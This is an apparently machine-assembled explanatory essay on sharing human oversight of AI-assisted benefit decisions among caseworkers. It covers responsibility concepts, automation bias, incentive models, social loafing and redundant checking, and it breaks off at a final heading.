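# Sharing responsibility for supervising AI-assisted decisions within an organisation

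## What supervising an AI-assisted decision involves

Banks, hospitals, employers and welfare agencies use AI systems to recommend decisions about people, and many have staff check the recommendations. An AI-assisted decision is one that an AI system recommends or makes and that people in the organisation have the job of checking. Supervisory responsibility is the duty to monitor the system, examine its outputs, and correct, stop or report it when it errs. Anyone who holds part of that duty is a supervisor, whatever their rank. When several people share the duty, this raises the questions of how much of it each person carries and who answers for an error that all of them let through. Moral philosophers have written about how to divide duties fairly and whether groups can bear responsibility, while psychologists have measured how well people monitor machines. The two bodies of work developed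 largely separately, and much of each concerns subjects far removed from the use of AI in organisations.

A hypothetical benefits office has four caseworkers, Ana, Ben, Chloe and Dev. It receives 1,000 claims a week, and for each claim an AI system recommends whether to pay and how much. The advice is wrong on 20 of the claims, and nobody knows in advance which ones. Checking one file carefully takes 6 minutes, so checking all 1,000 takes 100 hours. Ana catches 90% of the errors in the files she reads. Ben, Chloe and Dev each catch 60%.

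Offices like this are realistic. The European Commission's *Essential Services* guidance describes a system that analyses whether a person qualifies for unemployment benefit and makes a recommendation to a case handler. It classes the system as high-risk, a category subject to special duties under the EU's AI Act. The catch rates are invented but plausible. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026), a simulation of error review in a US food-assistance programme, assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors that an AI system has flagged, and also tests 60% and 100%. Those figures are assumptions too, and they apply to files already flagged. The four caseworkers get no such warning, so Ana's 90% seems rather high.

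### The tasks of supervision

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity in which one or more people monitor an AI system and intervene when its risks call for action. In the benefits office, monitoring and intervening involve six tasks.

Suppose the system counts a claimant's September wages twice and so recommends refusing her claim, and Ben has to review the file. He must read the recommendation and the evidence behind it and notice that they do not fit, which he can fail to do even if he reads both. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection with three preconditions: the relevant information must be available, and the supervisor must notice it and interpret it correctly. Diligence might help Ben if the payslips are on page nine of the file, but not if they are in a database he cannot open. A single catch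 rate of 60% is also a simplification, because people are poor at long stretches of passive monitoring and Ben probably reviews his fortieth file of the day less carefully than his fifth.

If he notices the double count, he overrides the recommendation and works out the entitlement himself. He should then report the fault, because the same mistake may be in files that Chloe is reading or that nobody is reading.

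The remaining two tasks require looking beyond a single file. Somebody has to audit the system's decisions over weeks or months, because a tendency to refuse people with irregular wages may be visible only in a table of 4,000 decisions. Somebody must also be able to stop the system if its faults are serious enough. Gaube and colleagues divide this work into three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight examines aggregate behaviour and leads to retraining or redesign. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual obligations. One person can have roles in several layers. A radiologist who corrects a faulty AI report and also reports the pattern to the people who maintain the system is doing real-time oversight and contributing to systemic oversight. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) likewise allows for a single overseer or a team.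 Dividing supervision therefore involves more than dividing up the files. Dev might read no files and still hold the most consequential share if he is the one who audits the system and can switch it off.

European law follows much the same list of tasks. Under the AI Act (European Commission, *Article 14*), the people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system's operation, suspend its use when there is reason to think it presents a risk, and keep the logs for at least six months. These duties apply to systems like the one in the benefits office from 2 December 2027, according to the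 Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 26 also leaves the organisation free to organise its own resources and activities when implementing oversight. An office could therefore comply by giving every file to Ana or by splitting the files four ways, provided that everyone who checks is competent and has the authority to act.

### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose Ben misses the double count and the office refuses the claim. A colleague says Ben is responsible. That could mean at least four things, which the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart distinguished and *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies to AI systems. The paper's worked example is a collision between an uncrewed ship and a crewed one, so using the framework for a benefits office extends it to a less visible kind of harm.

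Ben is causally responsible for the refusal if he was one of its causes, even if he was not the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest testing whether his conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that were together sufficient for the outcome. Ben's approval and the system's faulty advice both pass this test, and the manager's decision to send him the file very likely does too.

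Role responsibility consists of the tasks, moral duties and legal duties that come with a position. Porter and colleagues say that these responsibilities should be clearly assigned, suited to their context, achievable for the person, and compatible with the person's other duties. If an office told Ben to check 300 files in ten hours, the task would not be achievable, because at 6 minutes per file it would take thirty hours.

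Liability is exposure to legal sanction. In the tort of negligence, for instance, a claimant must show that the defendant owed her a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm fell within the scope of the duty. An employer can also be liable for an employee's torts, regardless of its own conduct. Porter and colleagues leave aside public law, which would often decide a dispute over a refused benefit.

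In their account, moral responsibility has two stages. An outcome is attributable to Ben if he was a cause of it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. It is then fair to ask him for his reasons. He is accountable, and so deserves resentment or blame, only if he also fell short of a moral duty or of the care that people generally owe one another. A caseworker who spent the full six minutes on the file and still missed the error might owe the claimant an explanation but not deserve her anger.

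Porter and colleagues hold that causing a harm is necessary for being liable or morally responsible for it, and that liability also requires a legal duty, but neither condition is enough. Knowing who handled a file and whose job it was therefore doesn't settle who is to blame. An AI system can cause harm and can have tasks, but Porter and colleagues argue that it has no legal duties or liability, because no legal system treats an AI system as a legal person, and no moral duties or moral responsibility, because it cannot choose to act otherwise. Any blame must therefore fall on people or on the institution.

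Role responsibility is a forward-looking duty to see to something that has not happened yet, while liability and moral responsibility are backward-looking and concern blame or a demand for an answer after the event. Berber and Mijić (2024), in *Understanding Moral Responsibility in Automated Decision-Making*, illustrate the forward-looking kind with a sea captain, who must see that the passengers arrive safely. The captain can delegate the navigation, the engines and the lifeboat drill, but keeps a supervisory duty to see that the passengers are safe. The manager of the benefits office is in much the same position after handing out the files. Someone who fails in a forward-looking duty can become responsible in the backward-looking sense, but people can also be morally responsible for things that nobody had obliged them to do.

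### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice without enough checking. It produces errors of commission, as when Ben approves the mistaken refusal, and errors of omission, as when he ignores a problem in the file because the system has raised no alarm. In an early aviation experiment by Mosier and colleagues, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the engine that was not burning. Of these pilots, 75% complied, while 25% of those using a traditional checklist made the same mistake. The bias persists with newer tools. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions labelled as coming from an AI system when correcting them took extra effort or when they viewed AI more favourably. The bias also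 varies between groups. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), which counted only errors of commission, reports a rate of 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at the US military academy at West Point, so it is reasonable to assume that supervisors like Ana and Ben are unequal.

Following bad advice can reflect different failings. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) calls automation bias weak when a person follows the system without looking at accessible evidence against it, and strong when the person has attended to that evidence and follows the system anyway. If Ben never turns to the payslips, his bias is weak, and the fault is a kind of negligence. If he sees that the September wages appear twice and approves the refusal because the system is usually right, his bias is strong. He has given the system's judgement more authority than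 his own, which Jovchevski and colleagues argue defeats the purpose of having a person there.

Their main evidence for the strong form comes from pathology. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of 560 AI-supported assessments, they moved to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. This corrected a wrong first judgement in 29 cases and reversed a right one in 38, about 7% of all the assessments. That total includes assessments where the advice was good, so the share of wrong recommendations that persuaded the experts must have been higher. The 7% is therefore not comparable with Ben's 40% miss rate, which counts only files where the system has erred. Time pressure did not change how often these reversals happened, but it made the experts' estimates worse when they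 did.

A caseworker with a vague doubt could reasonably go along with the benefits office's system, which is right on 98 files in every 100. Jovchevski and colleagues argue that trust is excessive whenever it exceeds what the system's actual abilities warrant, however confident the person feels. That alone does not show that the caseworker would be wrong to defer, because one bad result from trusting a generally better judge does not make the trust excessive. Their example of a loan officer is more persuasive. He thinks an applicant with irregular income is probably creditworthy, and he knows that the scoring system was built on data with too few such applicants, yet he accepts its high-risk label because the system has generally served him well. His trust is excessive because he has a specific reason to distrust this output. Ben has one as well, because the wages visibly appear twice.

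Jovchevski and colleagues do not count an error as automation bias if the person could not practically have reached the contrary evidence or had an unreasonable workload. If the office gives Ben forty seconds a file, we can infer very little about his character from the errors he passes, because the rota gave him too little time to check.

### Responsibility gaps and many hands

A responsibility gap is a harm for which it seems that nobody can fairly be held responsible. On Berber and Mijić's account, it arises when no person involved meets the usual conditions of control and knowledge, and the machine cannot meet them either. A fully automatic system takes control away from its users. Giving a person the final decision restores control, but that person may not know how the system reached its recommendation and so may have no good way to judge it. The gap is narrower where a supervisor can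 check the output directly against the file, as Ben can by adding up payslips without understanding the model. It is wider for outputs such as a predicted risk of fraud, which no document in the file can confirm. Berber and Mijić also cite a classification with five gaps, in which there may be nobody to give a public account, nobody to blame, nobody to pay compensation, nobody with a duty to prevent the harm, or nobody disposed to take responsibility.

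The problem of many hands is the difficulty of finding a responsible individual when many people contributed to an outcome. Dennis Thompson named it in 1980, writing about government, where so many officials shape a decision that it is "difficult even in principle" to say who is morally responsible for the result. Better records do not always solve it. Berber and Mijić describe cases where no individual meets the conditions for responsibility; where everyone did their duty and the harm arose from the way their actions combined; and where some people did fail, but the damage is out of proportion to anything they did. Any of these could arise in the benefits office among four caseworkers, a manager and a software supplier. Unlike a responsibility gap, the problem can occur without a machine. Sharing a task can also reduce the effort people put into it, which psychologists call social loafing.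 Some philosophers would look beyond the individuals and treat the office itself as a group agent, an organised body that can form judgements and act on them.

### Three questions for the benefits office

The claimant whose wages were double-counted has lost money she was owed, and the office now has three things to decide, starting with who should check the recommendations. Ana has a one in ten chance of missing a wrong recommendation that reaches her, and each of her colleagues has a four in ten chance, so the choice of checker affects how many claimants lose out. An outcome standard measures the arrangement by the errors caught and harm prevented, less the cost of checking.

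Ana may see the matter differently if she is given most of the 100 hours because of her accuracy. Under a fairness standard, each caseworker's share of the work and of the exposure to blame must be justifiable to that caseworker. The arrangement that catches the most errors may not meet that standard.

The refusal letter went out after a system erred, a manager assigned the file and Ben approved it. Who answers to the claimant for it: Ben, all four caseworkers, the manager or the office?

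## Assigning the checks to get the best results

### The outcome standard

An office that judges a rota by its results has to decide which results count. Counting only misdirected money seems too narrow, because a £200 underpayment to a family behind on its rent would then be exactly as bad as a £200 overpayment. Utilitarians count the effects on everyone. The political philosopher Robert Goodin, in *Utilitarianism as a Public Philosophy* (1995), uses a definition by which outcomes are good to the degree that they secure the greatest benefit to all concerned. In the benefits office, that includes claimants who receive too little, taxpayers who fund payments that nobody was owed, people whose claims wait while staff check other files, and caseworkers, whose exhaustion matters even in a week when it causes no errors.

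On this standard, the value of a rota is the harm it prevents, minus the harm supervisors do by overriding good advice, minus the cost of their hours. The expected harm prevented by a single check is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, times the harm the error would do if it went out, times the chance that the checker catches it. If total hours stay at 100, wrong overrides are rare and all errors do equal harm, the best rota is the one that catches the most errors.

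### The case for the ablest supervisor

A short argument then favours giving the checks to whoever does them best:

1. The main purpose of supervision is to prevent harm from wrong decisions.
2. Some people catch more errors than others.
3. The office can move a check from one person to another.
4. So it should move each check to the person most likely to catch an error.

Goodin supplies much of the support for this, although his own examples are terrorist bombings, child neglect and the duties of states. His term "task-responsibility" means much the same as role responsibility. In his view, a task falls to a particular person largely because she is able to do it. She may be well placed to notice when somebody needs to act, or she may have the resources that the task requires. He leaves open whether reasons unconnected with results matter too, and he doesn't claim that ability settles who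 should do what. Ability could also matter as a principle of fairness, but that is a separate argument.

Goodin also explains how a duty that everyone shares can become one person's job. If a swimmer is drowning off a crowded beach, everyone there has some duty to help, but if they all jump in, they will get in each other's way and more people may drown. It is better for the beach authority to appoint a lifeguard. It should choose a strong swimmer, but her special duty comes from the appointment, not from her strength. Goodin makes a similar point about hospitals, where patients do better with their own doctor than with a little of every doctor's time.

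The benefits office owes every claimant a correct decision, and the rota assigns that general duty to a particular person. The comparison with the beach is imperfect because rescuers get in each other's way, whereas Ana and Ben could read the same file without doing so. The lifeguard case therefore gives no reason to rule out redundant checking. It also supports giving somebody the job more strongly than it supports choosing the ablest person. Goodin himself says that some doctors and lawyers are better than others, but that any one of them is better than all of them at once.

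On his account, the manager has obligations too. He argues that anyone given a duty must also be given the resources to carry it out, so Ana's hours must rise with her files. In his analysis, "seeing to it" that something happens means satisfying oneself that some process will bring it about, checking from time to time that the process still works, and changing it if it does not. A manager who gave Ana the files in January and never looked at her results again would not have seen to it that the work was done well, even if Ana happened to do it well.

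### What the office would gain

Suppose first that the four caseworkers share the files equally and at random. Each spends 25 hours on 250 files, which contain 5 errors on average. Ana catches 4.5 of hers, and Ben, Chloe and Dev catch 3 each, so the office catches 13.5 of the 20 errors.

If Ana instead gets 40 hours and the others get 20 each, she reads 400 files containing 8 errors and catches 7.2. Each of her three colleagues reads 200 files containing 4 errors and catches 2.4, so together they also catch 7.2. The office catches 14.4 errors in the same 100 hours.

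Catching 0.9 more errors a week comes to about 47 a year, each of which would have given a claimant the wrong amount. The office could instead use the gain to save time. With Ana on 40 hours, it could still catch the original 13.5 errors if her colleagues did 52.5 hours between them instead of 60, although 75 files would then go unread.

Still, catching 0.9 more errors is a modest gain for a change that takes up Ana's whole working week. Training that raised her colleagues' catch rate from 60% to 66% would do as much under the equal split. The office could also change which files Ana reads. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 claims are for help with rent, and an error in one of them does five times the harm of an error elsewhere. If an ordinary error does one unit of harm, the 20 errors would do 36 units in total. Random equal shares prevent 24.3 of these, and giving Ana 40 hours of random files prevents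 25.9. If Ana works only 25 hours but reads all the rent claims and 50 others, the office still catches 13.5 errors, as it does with equal shares, but prevents 27.9 units of harm because more of the errors it catches are in rent claims.

### Fatigue and absence

The figure of 14.4 assumes that Ana catches the same share of errors in a 40-hour week of checking as in a 25-hour one. If her average over the longer week fell below about 79%, the office would catch fewer than 13.5 errors, and the equal split would be better. If she still catches 90% in the first 25 hours, the extra 15 are worthwhile as long as she catches more than 60% of the errors in them, because a colleague would have caught 60% in the same files.

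It is uncertain how far a real caseworker's catch rate would fall. Hallsworth writes in *Who wants to be the human in the loop?* that vigilance declines over long periods of monitoring, and cites a Boston Consulting Group survey of 1,488 workers that linked a high degree of AI oversight to 12% more mental fatigue. This supports the general worry, but the survey didn't measure how many errors tired people miss. The office would need to measure Ana's catch rate late in the week and compare it with her colleagues'.

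Relying on Ana also means the office catches fewer errors when she is away. In a week when she is ill and nobody takes over her files, it catches 7.2 errors if she normally works 40 hours and 9 if she normally works 25. But she would have to be away for a third of the year before the equal split caught more errors overall, so ordinary sickness and holidays are a weak objection to the longer hours.

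The danger is greater if Ana has a blind spot. She might be excellent with wages and poor with self-employed income, but an average of 90% would hide this, and nobody else would see the files she had passed. The danger is greater still if she is the only person who audits the system or knows how to stop it, because those tasks cannot wait until she returns. Goodin notes more generally that assigning a duty to one person may let everyone else off too easily, and he recommends backup responsibilities, such as those of a godparent who steps in when the parents fail. Dev might hold the backup duty to stop the system, but he can only carry it out if he has kept the skill to tell when the system is going wrong.

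### Losing the skill

The argument for the ablest supervisor treats 90% and 60% as fixed, but these figures may partly reflect how much practice each person has had. If Ana takes more of the files each year, her colleagues will get less practice and the gap could widen. The rota would then seem more justified every year because of an inequality it had helped to create. At 20 hours a week, Ben, Chloe and Dev still get plenty of practice, so the concern applies mainly to an office that stops giving its weaker supervisors any files.

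Ana could also lose skill, because reviewing a recommendation is different from working out an entitlement from the documents. The World Economic Forum's *The Oversight Paradox* (2026) argues that people need practice to oversee a system competently, and that the system takes that practice away. A lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may stop noticing what a draft has left out. The article compares this with aviation, where pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot, and recommends structured practice without AI. It is an opinion piece and doesn't measure the loss of skill.

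*The Institutional Window* (2026) gives a mathematical model of the same process. It assumes that people learn mainly from diagnosing the system's failures and lose skill on cases they do not work themselves. The share of cases that they must work to stay at the same level is

γ / (φπ + γ),

where π is the system's failure rate, φ governs how quickly skill grows and γ how quickly it erodes. As π falls, the share rises towards 100%, because a better system provides fewer failures to learn from. Suppose that φ is fifty times γ, so that people learn from a failure far faster than they forget. In the benefits office, where π is 2%, caseworkers would still have to work half of all claims themselves. If the failure rate fell to 1%, they would have to work two thirds.

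The paper calculates that a radiology department would need its radiologists to read more than nine in ten cases without decisive help from the machine, which would remove most of the time the machine saves. These results depend heavily on the assumption that checking a correct output teaches less than diagnosing a failure. If it teaches as much, the paradox disappears. That seems unlikely for an expert, but a newcomer probably learns a good deal about benefits law from files that turn out to be right. The model gives a reason to keep everyone in practice, but no reliable figure for how much practice they need.

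### Motivating people to look for rare errors

How many errors people catch also depends on their effort, which may fall when errors are rare. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, developed an economic model of this problem in 2025 and named it the human-AI contracting paradox. In their model, paying people to check a system carefully becomes more expensive as the system becomes more accurate. Yin, Su and Li (2026) generalise this result in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*.

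In their version, an employer pays a worker for accurate results but cannot see how hard the worker tries. The system errs with probability *p*. The worker chooses an effort level *e*, which costs him *c(e)* and gives him a probability *q(e)* of catching an error if there is one. Each extra bit of effort costs more than the last and improves detection by no more than the last. The worker is rational, knows all these quantities and considers only his pay and the cost of his effort.

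Suppose the office pays Ben an amount *R* for every file that turns out right. A little more effort raises his expected pay by *R* × *p* × *q′(e)*, where *q′(e)* is the resulting improvement in detection. It costs him *c′(e)*. He stops trying harder when the two are equal, so to obtain a given level of effort the office must pay

*R* = *c′(e)* / (*p* × *q′(e)*).

Because *p* is in the denominator, halving the system's error rate doubles the payment. In a simple case that Yin and colleagues use elsewhere in the paper, *q(e)* = *e* and *c(e)* = *e*²/2. To get Ben to catch 60% of errors in this case, the office must pay him 30 units per correct file when the system errs 2% of the time, and 120 units when it errs 0.5% of the time. His effort costs him only 0.18 units per file at either error rate. The payment is much larger than the cost of his effort because he collects it on nearly every file,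 including all those that would have been right if he had done nothing.

Random spot checks don't solve this, and neither do bonuses for high overall accuracy or for agreeing with other checkers. Yin and colleagues prove that under any scheme based only on observed accuracy, the payment needed to sustain effort grows without limit as the error rate approaches zero. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) finds a related effect in a model of investment. In the model, better AI makes success more likely even when the worker shirks, so honest effort becomes more expensive to motivate.

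According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Bastani and Cachon's work implies that an organisation may rationally delay adopting a better system, rely on it entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable one that keeps people engaged. The Initiative also says that professional norms alone will not sustain attention when AI rarely fails. Yin and colleagues' mathematics cannot establish this claim about norms, because it assumes that workers care only about pay and effort. Ben is on a salary and may well want claimants to get what they are owed. He may also misjudge the system. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) adds workers' mistaken beliefs about AI capability as another influence on their effort. If Ben thinks the advice is wrong on one claim in 1,000, he has even less reason to check it.

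Lower effort doesn't always mean worse results, either. Under the equal split, the office catches 67.5% of errors and lets 6.5 through each week. With an improved system that made only 10 errors a week, more than 6.5 would get through only if the caseworkers' average catch rate fell below 35%. If the supplier cut the errors to 5, the office would let fewer through than before even if everyone stopped checking. The paradox is most worrying when a small improvement in the system leads people to put much less effort into checking.

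For the field experiment in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations that some of them received. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the weaker AI, who on average put in more effort and time. This is stronger evidence than the models provide because it measured what people did, but recruiters hired for a single task may behave differently from caseworkers with colleagues and careers.

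Attentive people can also get disappointing results. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study in which Alex Moehring and collaborators found that hundreds of radiologists did about as well with an AI tool as without it, although the tool alone outperformed roughly three quarters of them. The radiologists responded to the tool's predictions but gave them too little weight, and they overlooked that it was often using the same information they were. Paying them to try harder might not have helped.

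Where checkers put in too little effort, Yin and colleagues propose that the employer make the system give a wrong answer on a small, random share of tasks and pay workers a bonus for each one they correct. The reward for checking then depends on how many errors the employer plants, however good the system becomes. In the same simple case, if the office planted errors in 5% of files and paid a bonus of 12 units for each one corrected, Ben would again catch 60%, at an expected cost of 0.36 units per file instead of about 30. Planted errors would also let the office measure how Ana's catch rate changes over a long week.

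The scheme works only if caseworkers cannot recognise the planted errors without checking them. Yin and colleagues suggest reusing mistakes that the system made and people later corrected. A benefits office would also have to make sure that a planted refusal never reached a claimant. At a rate of 5%, the office would plant 50 errors a week to help find 20 real ones, a considerable burden for four people.

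It may be cheaper to make the checks easier or to direct them at the files most likely to be wrong. Cachon says that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve results, so the benefits office might display the payslips beside the recommendation. The Wharton initiative also advises organisations to prefer AI that is predictably strong at some tasks and weak at others, because people then know where to look. The office cannot know which 20 recommendations are wrong, but it might learn which kinds of claim go wrong most often. Suppose 16 of the errors fall among 250 claims with irregular wages. If Ana reads those and her three colleagues share the rest, each person works 25 hours and the office catches 16.8 errors, compared with 14.4 when Ana reads random files for 40 hours.

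## Whether two supervisors catch more errors than one

In all the rotas described so far, one caseworker reads each file, and any error she misses reaches the claimant. The obvious remedy is redundant checking, which means having two or more people check the same output. Safety experts recommend it for nuclear and chemical plants and for aircraft, and the EU's AI Act requires it for some biometric identifications. Calculations of how many errors a second checker would catch are encouraging, but experiments on people who monitor machines in pairs are much less so.

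### The case for a second check

The idea comes from engineering. If a component fails one time in ten, two independent components working in parallel both fail one time in a hundred, and three all fail one time in a thousand. The same reasoning applies to people if one checker's chance of missing an error doesn't depend on whether another has missed it. Where each checker catches a share *p* of the errors, all *n* of them miss a share (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so together they catch

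1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

Two supervisors, Ben and Chloe, each catch 60% of errors. If their misses are independent, 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of errors get past both of them, so together they catch 84%. Adding Dev raises the figure to about 94%. Ana and Ben together catch 96%.

Suppose the benefits office doubles its checking time to 200 hours a week, with Ana and Ben both checking one half of the claims and Chloe and Dev both checking the other. Each half contains ten errors. Ana and Ben catch 9.6 and Chloe and Dev catch 8.4, for a total of 18 out of 20, up from 13.5 with one reader per file. The extra 100 hours catch 4.5 more errors, or one for about every 22 hours of checking, compared with one for about every 7 hours in the original 100.

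These figures apply only if one objection is enough to stop a recommendation. If the office overrides the system only when both readers object, Ben and Chloe catch 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of errors, which is worse than either of them alone. But the one-objection rule also increases false alarms. If each reader wrongly objects to 1% of the 980 sound recommendations, one reader raises about 10 false alarms a week and two raise nearly 20, and somebody has to settle them.

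### Errors that both people miss

Ben and Chloe had the same training, read the same documents and see the same recommendation, so they will probably miss many of the same errors. A correlation coefficient *r* can express the overlap. It is 0 if their misses are independent and 1 if they miss exactly the same errors. For two people with the same catch rate, the share of errors that both miss is

(1 − *p*)² + *r* × *p*(1 − *p*).

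If the correlation between Ben's and Chloe's misses is 0.5, they both miss the same 28% of errors (16% + 12%) and together catch 72%. The second reading adds 12 percentage points, instead of the 24 it would add if their misses were independent.

Two careful people working separately could easily produce a correlation of 0.5. Suppose half the errors are easy, and each caseworker catches 95% of those. The other half are hard, and each catches 25%. Each caseworker still catches 60% overall. Together they miss almost none of the easy errors but 56% of the hard ones, or about 28% of all errors.

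A second reader with the same training as the first would help little with the hard errors. If Ana is weak on self-employed income, a colleague who knows that subject could add a good deal to her checks, even if he catches only 60% of errors overall.

### What else the second reader could do

Most offices cannot double their hours. With 100 hours, the benefits office can have one person check all 1,000 files or two people check the same 500. If each reader catches 60% of the errors in the files they check, two readers catch 84% of the errors in half the files, which is 42% of all the errors. Checking every file once catches 60%. With Ana's higher rate included, the office would catch 9 errors a week by double-checking half the files, instead of 13.5 by checking them all once.

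Spreading double checks evenly is therefore a poor use of limited time, but a few well-chosen ones may be worthwhile. If Ben and Chloe's misses are independent, her reading of a file he has already checked catches another 24% of the errors originally in it. Her reading of an unread file catches 60%. The second reading is therefore better only where an error is at least two and a half times as likely, or as harmful, as in the unread file. If their misses correlate at 0.5, an error must be at least five times as likely or as harmful.

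The claims with irregular wages easily pass that test, since they contain 16 errors in 250 files while the other 750 files contain 4. Suppose Ana reads all 250 and Ben rereads them, while Chloe and Dev read 500 of the others. Ana and Ben catch 15.4 errors and Chloe and Dev catch 1.6, for a total of 17. The office caught 16.8 when Ana read those claims alone and Ben read his share of the rest. The gain is tiny because Ana misses so few errors, and it disappears if Ben catches fewer than half of them.

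### Why two people may each do less

Ben may also read less carefully because he knows that Chloe will read the same file. If each of them then caught less than about 37% of errors, the pair would catch less than the 60% Ben catches alone, even if their misses were independent. If their misses correlated at 0.5, the pair would do worse than Ben alone if each caught less than about 48%.

Social loafing of this kind is well known outside automation. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA on how people use automated aids, cites a 1989 experiment by Harkins and Szymanski. People in groups of three thought of only 75% as many uses for an object as they did alone, and the groups made more than twice as many errors at spotting brief flashes on a screen. A common explanation is that people work at a shared task only as far as they expect their own effort to make a difference to something they value.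 According to FORRT's *Social Loafing (Ringelmann Effect)*, they are likely to cut back if they think that nobody will recognise their contribution or that others have made it unnecessary. Chloe could reasonably think both about a file that Ben has already approved. Psychologists also describe diffusion of responsibility, in which each person feels less bound to act because others could.

A purely self-interested checker would slacken too. In the simple case from Yin and colleagues' payment model, Ben catches 60% of errors if the office pays him 30 units for every file that turns out right and the system errs on 2% of files. Suppose that Ben and Chloe both read each file and the office pays them 30 units each when it turns out right. This extends the model to a situation that Yin and colleagues do not use it for. Ben's effort now makes a difference only where Chloe has missed the error, so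 his catch rate is

0.6 × (1 − Chloe's catch rate),

and hers depends on his in the same way. The only rate at which neither wants to change is 37.5%, since 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375. Together they catch 61%, which is one point more than Ben caught alone, for twice the pay.

The result is worse if the payment is high enough to make one person working alone catch 90% of errors. Two people on that payment would each catch 47%, and together only 72%. *Redundancy and Reliability* likewise concludes that free-riding can make a system with more redundancy less reliable. Caseworkers who care about claimants would not behave quite like this, but the calculation shows that a pair can do badly even if neither person is unusually lazy.

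Larger groups may catch fewer errors than smaller ones. Scott Sagan, writing about guards at nuclear sites in 2004, calculated what would happen if each added person reduced everyone's reliability by about 15%. Crews of two or three would still outperform one person, but larger crews would do worse. The benefits office would show the same pattern if a caseworker working alone caught 60% of errors and each added colleague lowered everyone's rate by 15 percentage points. Two caseworkers would together catch 70% of errors, three 66% and four 48%.

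### Experiments in a simulated chemical plant

Psychologists at the Technische Universität Berlin have spent years testing whether people put less effort into supervising a machine when they share the job. Participants run a simulated chemical plant, where they have three tasks. They calculate orders for chemicals, open and close valves to change the coolant, and monitor an automatic system that diagnoses the state of each reaction chamber and proposes what to do. To check a diagnosis fully, a participant has to click on two readings, such as temperature and pressure. Every check takes time away from the other two tasks.

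In experiments from 2007 and 2013, people who believed a partner was monitoring the same system checked it less often and were more likely to miss its failures. But people working alone checked nearly everything, so a pair had almost no room to do better.

In *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016) compared people supervising an automated system alone with people supervising it in pairs. All but one of the 36 participants were students. Partners sat next to each other, separated by a partition and told not to talk, and knew that only their joint result would count. The system made 144 diagnoses in about 48 minutes, and all were correct, although the experimenters had told participants that it could make mistakes.

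People working alone fully checked 112 diagnoses on average, while people with a partner checked 85, a quarter fewer. Counting a diagnosis once even if both partners checked it, pairs checked 125.

Cymek and colleagues conclude that social loafing can cancel out the whole benefit of a second person, because the difference between the 125 diagnoses that pairs covered and the 112 that individuals covered was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.18). That conclusion seems too strong, because such a small experiment could easily miss a real improvement of 11%. Still, the improvement was small given that it took a second person's time. If two people had each still checked 112 diagnoses, and chosen them independently, they would have covered about 137 together, so the pairs achieved roughly half of that gain.

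More worryingly, the pairs lost most of their advantage over the session. They were clearly ahead in the first two of twelve periods, but then the people working alone began to check more and the people with partners began to check less. Nobody knows whether the decline would continue over months of working together. It might also be hard to detect by asking people, because those with partners reported about as much motivation as those without.

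This experiment measured how much people checked but not how many errors they found, because the system never failed. Two later experiments in Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) measured both. Participants with a partner again made fewer checks and found 25% fewer failures than those working alone. The pairs' combined results were no better than those of one person.

In the same experiments, members of some pairs expected feedback on their individual performance. These members checked the system and found its failures about as well as people working alone, so the pairs did better than individuals. This is the most useful finding for an office because the remedy is easy to apply. Ben and Chloe can both read a file while the office keeps a separate record of what each found.

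Telling people that they are accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in simulated flights where airline-style automation created opportunities for error. Imposing accountability on the pilots had no significant effect. Those who said they felt accountable for their performance double-checked more and made fewer errors, but the researchers found this only by looking back through the data, and conscientious pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Individual feedback is more concrete than a general demand for accountability, which may be why it worked better in Berlin.

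A second reader can still help when each person's catch rate falls by a quarter. Ben and Chloe would each drop from 60% to 45%, but if their misses were independent, they would still catch 70% together. If their misses instead correlated at 0.5, they would catch 57%, slightly less than the 60% Ben catches alone. Both problems are quite ordinary, and together they make the second reader worse than useless, though neither would do so alone. Very accurate people have even less to gain. Above a catch rate of about 89%, losing a quarter cancels the benefit of a second person even if the misses are independent.

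### Checking after somebody else

The partners in the simulated plant worked at the same time, but in an office, files are more likely to pass from one person to the next. *Lean back or lean in?* (2023) summarises a 2022 experiment by Cymek and Manzey in which two people checked the quality of chemical products one after the other. When the second person saw that the first made almost no mistakes, they checked less often over time and therefore missed more of the remaining defects than people who did the whole check alone.

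This is a problem if Ana reads first. After she has read 1,000 files, only two still contain an error. If Chloe knows how good Ana is, she has good reason to expect no errors in the files she reads, and she will be right about nearly all of them. An office could hide the first reader's verdict from the second, or not reveal which files have already been read. The 2022 finding makes either measure sensible, but it does not show that either would restore Chloe's attention.

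### Looking without noticing

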